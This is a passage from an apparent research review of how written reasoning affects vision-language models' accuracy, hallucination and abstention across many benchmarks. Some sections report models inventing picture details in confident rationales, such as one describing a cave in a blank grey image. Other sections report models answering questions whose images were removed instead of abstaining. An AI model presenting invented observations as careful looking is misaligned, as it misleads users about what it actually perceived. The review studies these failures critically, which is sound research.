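Jin and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Averaged over the twelve tasks, the five open reasoning models scored between 2.3 points lower and 1.6 points higher than their ordinary counterparts, with a mean difference of −0.4 points. Jin and colleagues think this may be because training rewarded correct answers mainly on mathematics problems and neglected other abilities.

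Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the one commercial model in this comparison, gained 6.3 points over Gemini 2.0 Flash. It gained 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles and 18.0 on mathematics. It also gained 10.5 on knowledge questions and 8.5 on counting, where the reasoning prompt had lowered the average for ordinary models. It lost 8.3 points on spatial questions, and other researchers have found larger losses there. Reasoning models can evidently do well at counting, though part of the gain may come from differences in the two models' training.

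Reasoning looks more helpful in later open models. In *When to Think and When to Look*, Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 ten times on each question in MMMU's validation set. They allowed very long outputs so that few rationales would be cut off before reaching an answer. The reasoning versions had higher overall accuracy at every size from 4 to 32 billion weights, and the small models gained most. This reverses the pattern in the puzzles, perhaps because many MMMU questions depend on calculation and subject knowledge, and because developers had trained these small models to reason.

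The non-reasoning versions often did as well or better in art, history and music, where recognition and recall matter more. On easy questions, reasoning roughly doubled the typical output length of the 4- and 8-billion-weight models for only a modest gain. A 32-billion-weight reasoning model failed all ten attempts at one question that the non-reasoning version answered correctly with a single token.

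*VisRes Bench* (2025) gives stronger evidence for reasoning. Thinking improved every model tested on its visual puzzles. Without thinking, the open models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5 did best, with only a small gap between its high and low thinking settings.

The comparison between answering with and without written reasoning is missing for the best models of late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has no direct-answer condition, and *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* tested its four commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only with thinking on. The best of all the models it tested scored 7.2% on giving the number of blocks of every colour, so long rationales had not solved that task.

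### Errors that begin with the picture

Jin and colleagues split mathematics and logic questions into smaller ones, called probes, to find out which part of a problem causes difficulty. A visual probe requires the image. For a geometry problem, it might ask how two triangles in the diagram are related, with the answer "similar". A textual probe provides the information from the image as text and asks for the rest, such as the value of y in (12 − 8)/y = y/8.

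Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual probes than on the textual ones. Visual scores also correlated more closely with scores on the full problems, at 0.84 against 0.70 in mathematics and 0.88 against 0.79 in logic. With at most 22 models, those differences in correlation could be due to chance. The 20-point gap is better evidence, although it may be partly because the textual questions were easier. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the probes, and a manual check found 93.0% of the mathematics probes and 88.5% of the logic probes correct.

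The kinds of error models make support the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues attributed over 80% of errors on logic puzzles to "visual reasoning", meaning that the model perceived the picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify the errors of Qwen3-VL-8B on three sets of visual mathematics questions. It attributed 86.9% of them to misperception. The results may differ partly because the categories overlap. If a model fails to notice that two triangles are similar, a judge could call this either misperception or bad reasoning.

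A longer rationale often builds on an earlier mistake. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* examined 44 rationales that led to wrong answers and found that the model had misread the picture in 42 of them. Models often continued from the first misreading without correcting it.

### The quality and cost of rationales

Jiang and colleagues graded the rationales as well as the answers. Annotators listed the key steps for each reasoning question, and GPT-4o then judged two things:

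- recall = key steps that appear in the rationale ÷ all key steps
- precision = correct steps in the rationale ÷ all steps that describe the picture or draw a conclusion

GPT-4o's own rationales contained 51.2% of the key steps. Their precision was 73.3% for descriptions of the picture and 81.4% for conclusions. Kimi k1.5, which could be tested on only 150 questions, reached 78.1% and 89.8%. Even these models, the two best overall, got more than a fifth of their descriptions wrong, according to a judge that was also one of the models tested.

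*MME-CoT* also measures how much of a rationale is relevant to the question, but its scores exaggerate differences in relevance because Jiang and colleagues rescaled the share of relevant steps, r, as (r − 0.8)/0.2. QVQ-72B's score of 63.9% for picture descriptions therefore means that about 93% of its descriptions were relevant.

A larger problem came from reflections, passages in which a model reconsiders its work. Jiang and colleagues counted a reflection as valid if it corrected a mistake or confirmed a conclusion with a new insight. About 40% of reflections by QVQ-72B and Virgo-72B, and 28% of those by Kimi k1.5, did neither. Some of these only repeated earlier text, and others turned a correct conclusion into a wrong one.

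### Checking the picture again

To find where such reflection occurs, Jin and colleagues divided each rationale into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark whether the model reconsidered the image or its own argument in each. Reconsideration of the argument rose towards the middle and then fell, while reconsideration of the image declined steadily. They call this pattern "Look Light, Think Heavy". The model's attention to the image also fell as the rationale grew.

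The decline may be less dramatic than the name suggests. GPT-4.1 was instructed to count both doubts about visual elements and "actively describing" them as visual reflection. Many rationales begin by describing the picture, so the measure would fall even if models never reconsidered anything. A sentence such as "let me check the diagram again" also does not prove that the model used the image again.

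Training models to reason makes them correct themselves and express doubt more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some text-only and some with vision. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of the ordinary models'. Expressions of doubt appeared in 25–85% of the reasoning models' responses and 4–28% of the ordinary models'.

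The vision-language models' answers were right 16.1 points less often when they expressed doubt. Most of that gap probably reflects harder questions, because it almost disappeared when Nyandwi and colleagues compared several answers to the same question. In that comparison, answers that included self-correction were still right more often, by 15.3 points for the reasoning models. Revising a step therefore seems to matter more than expressing doubt.

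A model that checks the picture should notice when part of it is missing. Jin and colleagues tested abstention by covering essential information in MathVista images with mosaics, and the models mostly failed. Among four open models, including QVQ-72B, the reasoning models at least expressed more doubt about both the picture and their arguments. OpenAI's o3 did better in a single published example, though one case cannot show how reliably it abstains. It zoomed in on a pentagon, found that dark squares covered two angle measures, and asked the user for them after 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

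### Predicting when reasoning will help

If the benefit of written reasoning varies so much between questions, a system could save computation by reasoning only where it is likely to help. According to *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could correctly answer 32.1% of 1,000 sampled questions with no rationale, and 36.7% from its own description of the picture, without a reasoning stage.

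*Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?* (2026) tests whether a model's internal state contains the information needed to choose whether to reason. The researchers first ran InternVL and Qwen3-VL models on questions to establish where reasoning improved accuracy and how many tokens a correct answer required. They then trained a linear classifier to predict both from activity in the model's final layer. The classifier often predicted them correctly before the model had begun its answer, and the signals were clearer in the reasoning versions of the models than in the ordinary ones.

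The researchers also traced the signals to particular attention heads. Strengthening or weakening some heads in the lower layers changed the length of the output with little loss of accuracy. Adjusting others in the higher layers shifted the balance between perception and reasoning and raised accuracy by up to 5.3% across the benchmarks, though the typical result was lower.

A related method stops the model's reasoning early. *From Perception to Integration* found that the answer can often be read from the model's internal state before the rationale ends. A small detector that stopped the model at that point reduced reasoning tokens on two benchmarks and raised average accuracy, partly because some rationales would otherwise have ended without an answer. Both methods require access to the model's internal state, so outside researchers can use them on open models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or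 Claude Fable 5.2.

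## Longer reasoning and invented picture details

A long rationale can help a model solve a hard problem, but it also gives the model more chances to mention something that isn't in the picture. In tests from 2025, small open reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones, and their accuracy fell when the rationales became too long. The usual explanation is that a model attends less to the image as it writes. This decline is well documented, but evidence that it causes the errors is mixed. Some newer models make fewer visual errors with reasoning than without it.

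### Reasoning models and their base models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight open reasoning models with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. Two of the reasoning models had 3 billion weights and six had 7 billion. On five tests of perception and hallucination, the reasoning models did worse overall than their base models at both sizes.

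In one example, the models had to say whether a photograph of a baseball game contained a sports ball. The base model answered no because the ball wasn't visible. R1-OneVision, a reasoning model, answered yes on the grounds that "baseball games inherently involve a ball". Another rationale, about a juice stall, included the observation that no cups were visible, but its conclusion was that there was one, because a juice stall would need cups. In this case, a learned expectation overrode the model's correct reading of the picture. Other errors were simple misreadings, such as counting three people where there were four.

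The models' different weights could explain part of this gap. When Liu and colleagues kept the format of a rationale but left it empty, the reasoning models did worse on both perception and reasoning tests. If the written text were the only cause, removing it should have reduced the errors on perception tests. The extra training may have made the models worse at answering directly, or the empty format may have been too unfamiliar.

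The result also depends on the test. Wizwand's *Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation on HallBench*, an online leaderboard, lists a HallusionBench score of 50.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two reasoning models of the same size score higher, VLAA-Thinker at 54.7 and R1-OneVision at 52.5, while Vision-R1 scores slightly lower at 49.5. HallusionBench includes charts and maps that a model has to compare or interpret, so reasoning may help there in ways it cannot when a model is asked whether a cup is present.

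### Making rationales longer or shorter

Liu and colleagues controlled the length of rationales in three ways:

- Budget forcing sets a hard limit on the number of tokens in the rationale.
- Test-time scaling stops the model partway, adds the word "Wait" and has it continue.
- Latent state steering changes the model's internal state while it writes.

For steering, they sorted a model's rationales into long and short ones and averaged the internal states for each group, layer by layer. The difference between the averages gives a direction, d, which they added to the state during later runs:

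- d = S_long − S_short
- S_steered = S + αd

A positive α lengthens the rationale and a negative α shortens it, with α between −0.15 and 0.15. Steering may change more than length. Long rationales probably came from harder questions, so d could also reflect difficulty or doubt.

Across five models and six tests, accuracy usually rose with reasoning length up to a point and then fell. Accuracy peaked at a longer length on mathematics questions in MathVista than on MMHalu, a hallucination test. The published steering curves cover at most 600 tokens for reasoning tests and 300 for hallucination tests, so they show little about current commercial models, which can write tens of thousands.

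A long rationale is also a warning sign when researchers haven't manipulated its length. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the length of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's rationales predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.776, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that length causes hallucination, since a difficult picture can lead to both a long rationale and a wrong answer.

### RH-Bench and RH-AUC

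Liu and colleagues assembled RH-Bench from existing tests to measure reasoning and perception together. It has 500 reasoning questions from MathVision, MathVista, MMMU and ScienceQA, and 500 perception questions from MMHalu, MMVP, HallusionBench and VMCBench. Both halves mix multiple-choice and open-ended questions. GPT-4o grades the open-ended answers. It scores those on perception from 0 to 6, and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination. On multiple-choice perception questions, any wrong answer lowers the perception score, even if the model didn't invent any picture details.

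RH-AUC summarises how the two scores change with length. At each length T, the model gets a reasoning score R and a perception score H, which is higher when it hallucinates less. Liu and colleagues rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, sort the pairs by R and compute the area under the resulting curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ + Hᵢ₊₁) ÷ 2

Here is an example with invented scores, rescaled using the model's own lowest and highest values:

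| Rationale length | Reasoning score | Perception score | Rescaled R | Rescaled H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 40% | 58% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 150 tokens | 46% | 62% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 300 tokens | 50% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 600 tokens | 48% | 52% | 0.8 | 0 |

Sorted by reasoning score, the points are (0, 0.6), (0.6, 1.0), (0.8, 0) and (1.0, 0.8). The areas under the three line segments joining them are 0.48, 0.10 and 0.08, which add up to an RH-AUC of 0.66.

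Rescaling in this way can penalise an improvement. Suppose the perception score at 600 tokens rises from 52% to 60% and nothing else changes. The lowest perception score is now 58%, the rescaled values in the last column become 0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and RH-AUC falls to 0.55. The measure therefore has to be read together with plain accuracy:

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Rationale length on perception (tokens) | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
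|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | RL | 48.7% | 122 | 43.8% | 0.46 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | SFT + RL | 50.6% | 134 | 42.5% | 0.47 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | RL | 52.8% | 131 | 45.6% | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | SFT + RL | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | SFT + RL | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | RL | 62.0% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.55 |
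| MM-R1-7B | RL | 60.3% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | RL | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 0.63 |

RL is reinforcement learning, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model first learns to imitate sample rationales. LLM-R1-3B and R1-OneVision-7B have the same RH-AUC, but R1-OneVision-7B's perception accuracy is seven points higher.

Larger models generally did better. Ocean-R1 is the clearest case because its two versions had the same amounts of training data, and the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, had higher accuracies and a higher RH-AUC. Larger models' reasoning accuracy also varied less as rationales got longer.

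The evidence on training method is weaker. Among the 7-billion-weight models, average RH-AUC is 0.57 for those trained with reinforcement learning alone and 0.50 for those fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, but the second group has only two models. Those two also wrote the longest rationales on perception questions, so the effect of training method is hard to separate from that of length. Liu and colleagues found the same order on four perception tests, where the base model did best, followed by reinforcement learning alone and then by fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They did not retrain any models under controlled conditions, and every model was based on Qwen2.5-VL.

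### Stopping a rationale early

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 at commas, full stops and line breaks in their rationales and asked for an immediate answer. The model and rationale stayed the same and only the stopping point changed, so the test avoids the training differences that complicate comparisons with a base model.

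Accuracy rose on all four tests early in the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On HallusionBench and MMStar, which depend heavily on visual detail, it fell by over 2% from its peak. This drop almost cancelled the benefit of reasoning, but full reasoning was not clearly worse than direct answering.

GPT-5 then classified the errors Vision-R1 made after full reasoning. It attributed 55.23% to misperception, 33.05% to faulty logic, and the rest to missing or wrong knowledge. Perception errors that the model could have avoided by stopping earlier made up 32.35%, apparently of all errors. These avoidable errors were more common on HallusionBench and MMStar than on the mathematics and logic tests, which supports the idea that extra reasoning can help with logic while impairing recognition.

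The 32.35% figure probably overstates the damage, because an error counted as avoidable if the model was right at any earlier stop. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of five stops would be right at least once 76% of the time. Tian and colleagues call the measure loose. The decline in average accuracy is better evidence, because lucky guesses at different stops cannot produce it in the same way.

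### Attention to the image

Both groups explain the errors by a loss of attention to the picture. The proposed process has several steps:

1. The model encodes the image once, so the number of visual tokens stays fixed while the rationale grows.
2. Each new token divides its attention among all earlier tokens, and the growing text takes a larger share.
3. The next words then depend more on what the model has already written and less on the picture.
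4. Where the text leaves a detail open, a learned expectation fills it in, such as a cup at a juice stall.
5. The invented detail joins the text, and later tokens can build on it.

Some decline in attention to the image is inevitable as reasoning gets longer, because attention weights add up to 1. If a model spread them evenly over 256 visual tokens and 44 question tokens, the image would receive 85%. After 600 tokens of reasoning, it would receive 28%, even though the model still weighted all tokens equally. Real attention is uneven, but a falling share alone does not show that the model has stopped using the image.

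Reasoning models also attend less to the image than their base models. Liu and colleagues found this for R1-OneVision, and *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same on 300 photographs from MSCOCO.

For *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026), annotators marked the parts of the image that matter for the answer to each of 900 questions. The researchers measured how much two Qwen3-VL reasoning models and GLM-4.6V-Flash attended to those regions. Between the start of the rationale and the end of the answer, this attention fell by 53% to 91%, depending on the model and test. On HallusionBench, the models attended less to the image throughout when their answers were wrong. On MathVista, they started with more attention for wrong answers than for correct ones and ended with less, so low attention is not an equally useful warning on every task.

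An attention weight indicates how strongly one layer draws on an earlier token, but not what information the layer takes from that token or whether the answer would change without it. In an example from *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered that a cricket bat was under the batter's body, and its attention to the image peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated outputs from the same family of models and found that total attention to the image did not explain the difference. Both papers' results come from older models without long rationales, but they show that a model can attend to a picture and still misread it.

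Studies also disagree about when errors occur. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found that hallucinated tokens came mostly late in long outputs, where attention to the image was low. However, in 270 answers to image questions, *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) found wrong claims concentrated in the first 20% of the text, often with strong but diffuse attention to the image. A later decline in attention cannot explain these early errors. The findings may differ because a long description begins with the obvious objects and reaches doubtful ones later, while a rationale often begins by reading the picture.

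### Removing the image partway through

A stronger test of cause is to change the model's access to the image. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, deleted every visual token after a model had written a set number of tokens. They tested eight open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 families. The accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

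| Image removed | Mathematics (WeMath) | Logic (LogicVista) | General (MMStar) | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3% | 50.9% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| After 50 tokens | 64.6% | 34.4% | 64.2% | 73.9% |
| After 100 tokens | 69.9% | 42.9% | 66.3% | 73.6% |

Removing the image after 50 tokens lowered scores by 16.5 points on logic but did not lower them on HallusionBench. Across all eight models, the largest loss on HallusionBench at that point was 1.9 points. If declining attention to the image caused most hallucinations on this test, cutting that attention to zero should have lowered scores more. On logic and mathematics, models evidently still needed the image after they began reasoning, even though their attention to it was already falling.

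The experiment has two limitations. Many HallusionBench answers ended within 100 tokens, which left little time for the image's influence to fade. The model also kept the question and its own first 50 tokens, whose internal states already contained information from the image.

If forgetting the image causes the decline, showing it again should improve accuracy. Tian and colleagues inserted the image again at four points in the rationale, and average accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. A reminder such as "I have to look back" helped less. They conclude that forgetting the image is the fundamental cause of the decline, but the gain could also arise because the repeated image comes after the question, so its tokens can draw on the question. Showing the image again after a short rationale would help separate the two explanations.

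### Errors carried from the rationale to the answer

Fang and colleagues used CHAIR to check the rationales and final answers of MM-Eureka and R1-OneVision separately for invented objects. When the rationale contained an invented object, most but not all answers did too, and the rate was higher than for the base model. When the rationale contained none, the answer almost never did.

Checking a rationale is therefore a promising way to find bad answers, at least for descriptions of everyday photographs. Errors in the rationale may not cause errors in the answer, though, because a cluttered or blurred picture could produce both. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment with Gemma 3, an unrelated scene graph barely changed the scores, so an answer may depend little on the text before it.

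A rationale can also pass CHAIR and still be wrong, because CHAIR checks only for certain invented objects. In the juice-stall example, the model described the picture correctly but then made a wrong inference.

### Newer models

Commercial models still make many visual errors on difficult tests. On the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), which asks about objects across several images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 scored 63.1%. Both models were released in 2025. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) uses questions that wrongly assume an object is present when the picture shows something similar. Such a question might ask about the wolf in a photograph of a husky. Every model tested scored below 75% on this hardest set, although the models recognised ordinary objects reliably. There seems to be no published comparison of how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 invents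 objects with and without reasoning.

The effect of reasoning varies widely by task in models where researchers can still turn it off. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.3% without reasoning and 69.8% at its default setting on *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,400 visual reasoning questions. Multi-step inference helps answer these questions, so the gain does not show that the model invented fewer details.

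*HalluWorld* (2026) measured perceptual and causal errors separately. Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's perceptual errors from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its causal errors from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. A model can answer the perceptual questions by reading its context carefully, but the causal ones require it to simulate what happens next, which leaves more room for invention. This suggests that extra reasoning helps when the model can check a fact and hurts when it has to supply missing information, though the result is only indirect evidence about pictures.

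*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026 on new drawings of 25 optical illusions. When asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Haiku gave the illusory answer 13% of the time at its lowest thinking setting and 3% with thinking on. Sonnet stayed below 1% in both conditions.

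Thinking did not help with some familiar figures. In the Kanizsa triangle, notches in three discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the effect, but both models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of their answers, with thinking on or off. In a check before the main experiment, the illusion's name and usual answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models replied.

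## Spatial questions and blank images

Written reasoning lowers most open models' accuracy on questions about position, depth and orientation, usually by about three points. The difference was much larger when researchers replaced each picture with a blank grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly and 43% when it reasoned first. Commercial models have also described images they were never given, although most of those tests used models from 2025.

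### Thirteen spatial benchmarks

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested seventeen models on thirteen sets of multiple-choice questions. Seven sets cover spatial relations within a single flat picture, such as where a cave is relative to some trees. The other six involve depth, several viewpoints or motion. In the plain prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a spatial-reasoning assistant and solve the question. In the chain-of-thought prompt, they also asked it to write out its thinking first.

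The average accuracies for the eight ordinary models were:

| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52% | 55.95% | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68% | 59.68% | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11% | 64.50% | −2.61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81% | 42.23% | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39% | 61.91% | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33% | 37.18% | −1.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35% | 62.26% | −3.09 |
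| GPT-4o | 65.05% | 65.55% | +0.50 |

Kancheti and colleagues report that reasoning lowers accuracy by 3% on average. The mean change in the table is only −2.1 points, but InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B scored so close to the 38.8% expected from random guessing that their scores had little room to fall. The other five open models dropped just over three points on average. Jin and colleagues had found a gain of 0.6 points on spatial questions, but from a single dataset.

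Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with reasoning on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks. Its largest loss was 7.7 points, on the roughly 1,200 questions in the three-dimensional half of CV-Bench. A net loss that large is significant by McNemar's test no matter how many answers changed. Some of the other benchmarks have fewer than 200 questions but count just as much in the average.

Some losses have causes other than misjudging space. On MMSI-Bench, where each question has several images, InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy fell from 30.6% to 12.7%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the model's outputs probably contained no valid answer. MMSI-Bench and MindCube, which also uses several images, account for more than half of the model's average loss.

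Eight of the reasoning models were based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and seven of them scored lower than that model did when it answered directly. Two of the seven, ThinkLite and GThinker, were less than 0.2 points behind, which is effectively a tie, while R1-OneVision was 15.8 points behind. ViGoRL and TreeVGR, which were explicitly trained in spatial reasoning, trailed by 2.0 and 1.6 points. Only Vision-G1 did better, by 0.6 points.

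Six of the eight did beat the base model when both reasoned. Their extra training seems to have recovered some or all of the accuracy the base model lost when it reasoned, without making reasoning better than answering directly.

### Hidden reasoning in GPT-5

Six of those eight reasoning models scored slightly higher with the plain prompt, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. However, the plain prompt does not forbid thinking, so these models may have written rationales anyway. With the plain prompt, GThinker often produced line breaks until it reached the length limit, and its accuracy fell by 23.1 points.

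The same problem affects the results for OpenAI's models. Kancheti and colleagues also tested four newer GPT models, and the two prompts gave nearly the same accuracy:

| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40% | 67.79% |
| GPT-5 | 69.65% | 69.00% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78% | 69.86% |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86% | 60.63% |

GPT-5 does hidden reasoning by default. OpenAI lets developers reduce this to "minimal", but Kancheti and colleagues do not say which setting they used. If they kept the default, all three GPT-5 models reasoned under both prompts, and the nearly equal scores show only that a visible rationale adds little after a hidden one.

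This also weakens their explanation for why the GPT models avoided large losses. They suggest that brevity prevents hallucination, since GPT-5-mini's rationales had about 350 characters and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's had 3,600. But the 350 characters are only the part that OpenAI lets users see. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, which allow a real comparison because they are not reasoning models, gained 0.5 and 0.4 points.

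### Thinking about solid objects

The earlier tests on objects built from coloured blocks allow a cleaner comparison, because the researchers could turn thinking on and off. With up to 1,024 thinking tokens, the twelve open models' average accuracy fell by 8.9 points, to 20.2%, when they counted the total number of blocks, and by 7.4 points when they counted visible floors. It rose by 13.8 points when they judged whether an object would fit in a container, which the models could do by writing down the dimensions and comparing them. Across all thirteen tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points.

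Many rationales ran into the token limit, so the models might have lost points on the block count simply because they had to stop early. The researchers checked this by raising the limit for the two largest models:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no thinking) | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| 1,024 | 24.2% | 17.2% |
| 2,048 | 27.6% | 13.0% |
| 4,096 | 26.2% | 13.4% |

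With four times as many tokens, Qwen3.5-27B regained only 2.0 of the 15.6 points it had lost, and Gemma4-31B lost more. The 1,024-token limit therefore explains little of the loss for these two models, though a much higher limit might help. Kimi-VL-A3B, whose thinking version broke down on several tasks, accounts for part of the average loss across the twelve models. Without that model, the average loss is 6.9 points.

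### Thinking about video

A person walking through a building has to judge what is in view and remember what is no longer visible. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OVO-S-Bench*, tested both abilities with 1,680 questions about 348 videos. Each question refers to a particular moment, and the model sees only frames from before it. Nine models answered with and without thinking:

| What the question requires | Average change with thinking (points) | Models that gained |
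|---|---|---|
| Judging the current view | −1.0 | 3 of 9 |
| Remembering and combining earlier views | +3.9 | 8 of 9 |
| Imagining a change or planning a route | −0.4 | 4 of 9 |
| Working out a map of the whole area | +2.2 | 5 of 9 |

The gain from combining earlier views is the clearest result, and it agrees with the gains that Jin and colleagues found on questions about several pictures. The loss on the current view is weak evidence of harm, because the average change would be −0.2 without InternVL-3.5-38B, which lost 7.7 points. Grok 4.1 Fast, the only commercial model in the comparison, gained 3.2 points on the current view and 5.2 on earlier views.

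Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the rationales that had led to wrong answers, along with the relevant frames. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5, GPT-5.4 attributed 60–80% of the errors to spatial claims that the frames did not support or to answers based on general knowledge with no reference to the video. They did not run the same analysis on correct answers, so the figure doesn't show how much these problems raise the chance of an error. Qwen3.5 instead often used all 32,000 of its thinking tokens without giving an answer.

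### A grey image

Kancheti and colleagues also replaced every picture in their thirteen benchmarks with a plain grey one of the same size. One version of the test kept the original answer options, and the other added "Cannot determine from the image", which was the correct answer to every question.

| Model | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, grey image | Chose "cannot determine", grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
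| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | 62.7% | 38.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with reasoning | 59.7% | 37.5% | 43.4% |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0% | 41.3% | 47.7% |
| ThinkLite | 62.6% | 42.5% | 36.0% |
| ViGoRL | 60.7% | 43.2% | 31.0% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3% | 44.5% | 25.3% |
| TreeVGR | 61.1% | 41.9% | 11.4% |
| R1-OneVision | 46.9% | 28.1% | 11.2% |
| Vision-R1 | 58.9% | 41.2% | 7.3% |
| GThinker | 62.5% | 44.2% | 5.6% |

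On grey images with the original options, seven of the eight reasoning models scored 2.3 to 5.6 points above the 38.8% expected from random guessing. They could do so only by using the wording of the questions and learned expectations. Vision-G1, the one reasoning model that beat its base model on real images, also had the highest score on grey ones, so some of its advantage may come from better guesses.

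The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a model could score low on the grey images by declining to answer rather than by guessing badly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 15% on OmniSpatial, one of the thirteen benchmarks, probably because it often declined to answer. GThinker and Vision-G1, which scored about 38% there, may simply have been more willing to guess.

The added option removes this ambiguity, because declining becomes the correct answer. In one example, ViGoRL was given an entirely grey image and had to say where a cave was in relation to some trees. It wrote that the cave entrance was "clearly situated at the bottom of the image", gave coordinates for it and answered "below", which is where caves usually are relative to trees. The rationale would look like careful observation to anyone who had not seen the image.

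Accuracy on the real images barely reflects this behaviour. GThinker and its base model are 0.2 points apart there, but the base model abstained about fourteen times as often. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning lowered accuracy by 3 points and abstention by 33. Every question in an ordinary benchmark has an answer, so a model is not penalised for always giving one. But when a user's photograph is too dark to show the object in question, a model that does not abstain gives an invented answer instead of a warning.

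Some prompts discouraged abstention. ViGoRL's prompt instructed it to select the most relevant option if the correct answer was unclear, and the OmniSpatial prompt instructed every model never to refuse. These instructions may explain some of the low scores, but they don't explain the drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which received the same OmniSpatial prompt in both conditions. GThinker's own prompt even instructed it to verify that the visual cues supported its reasoning.

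The test also lacks a matching condition in which the model sees the real image and can still choose the extra option, "cannot determine". That option was always the correct answer, so a model that often chose it whatever it saw would do well here but be useless in practice. The results measure how often models failed to abstain when they should have, but not how often they would abstain needlessly.

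### OpenAI's missing-image tests

OpenAI removed the images from questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, and measured how often its own models answered anyway. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3, an earlier reasoning model, answered 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Both models reason before answering, so a long rationale does not make this failure inevitable.

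The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December with GPT-5.2, gives these rates:

| Output instructions | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized the output instructions when they conflicted with abstaining. This fits the large gap between its two rates, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient instructions. The result complicates benchmark research in general, since researchers often require answers to be only a letter or number to make scoring easier.

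OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does not report a result for this test. The figures for GPT-5.2 are now a year old and are weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

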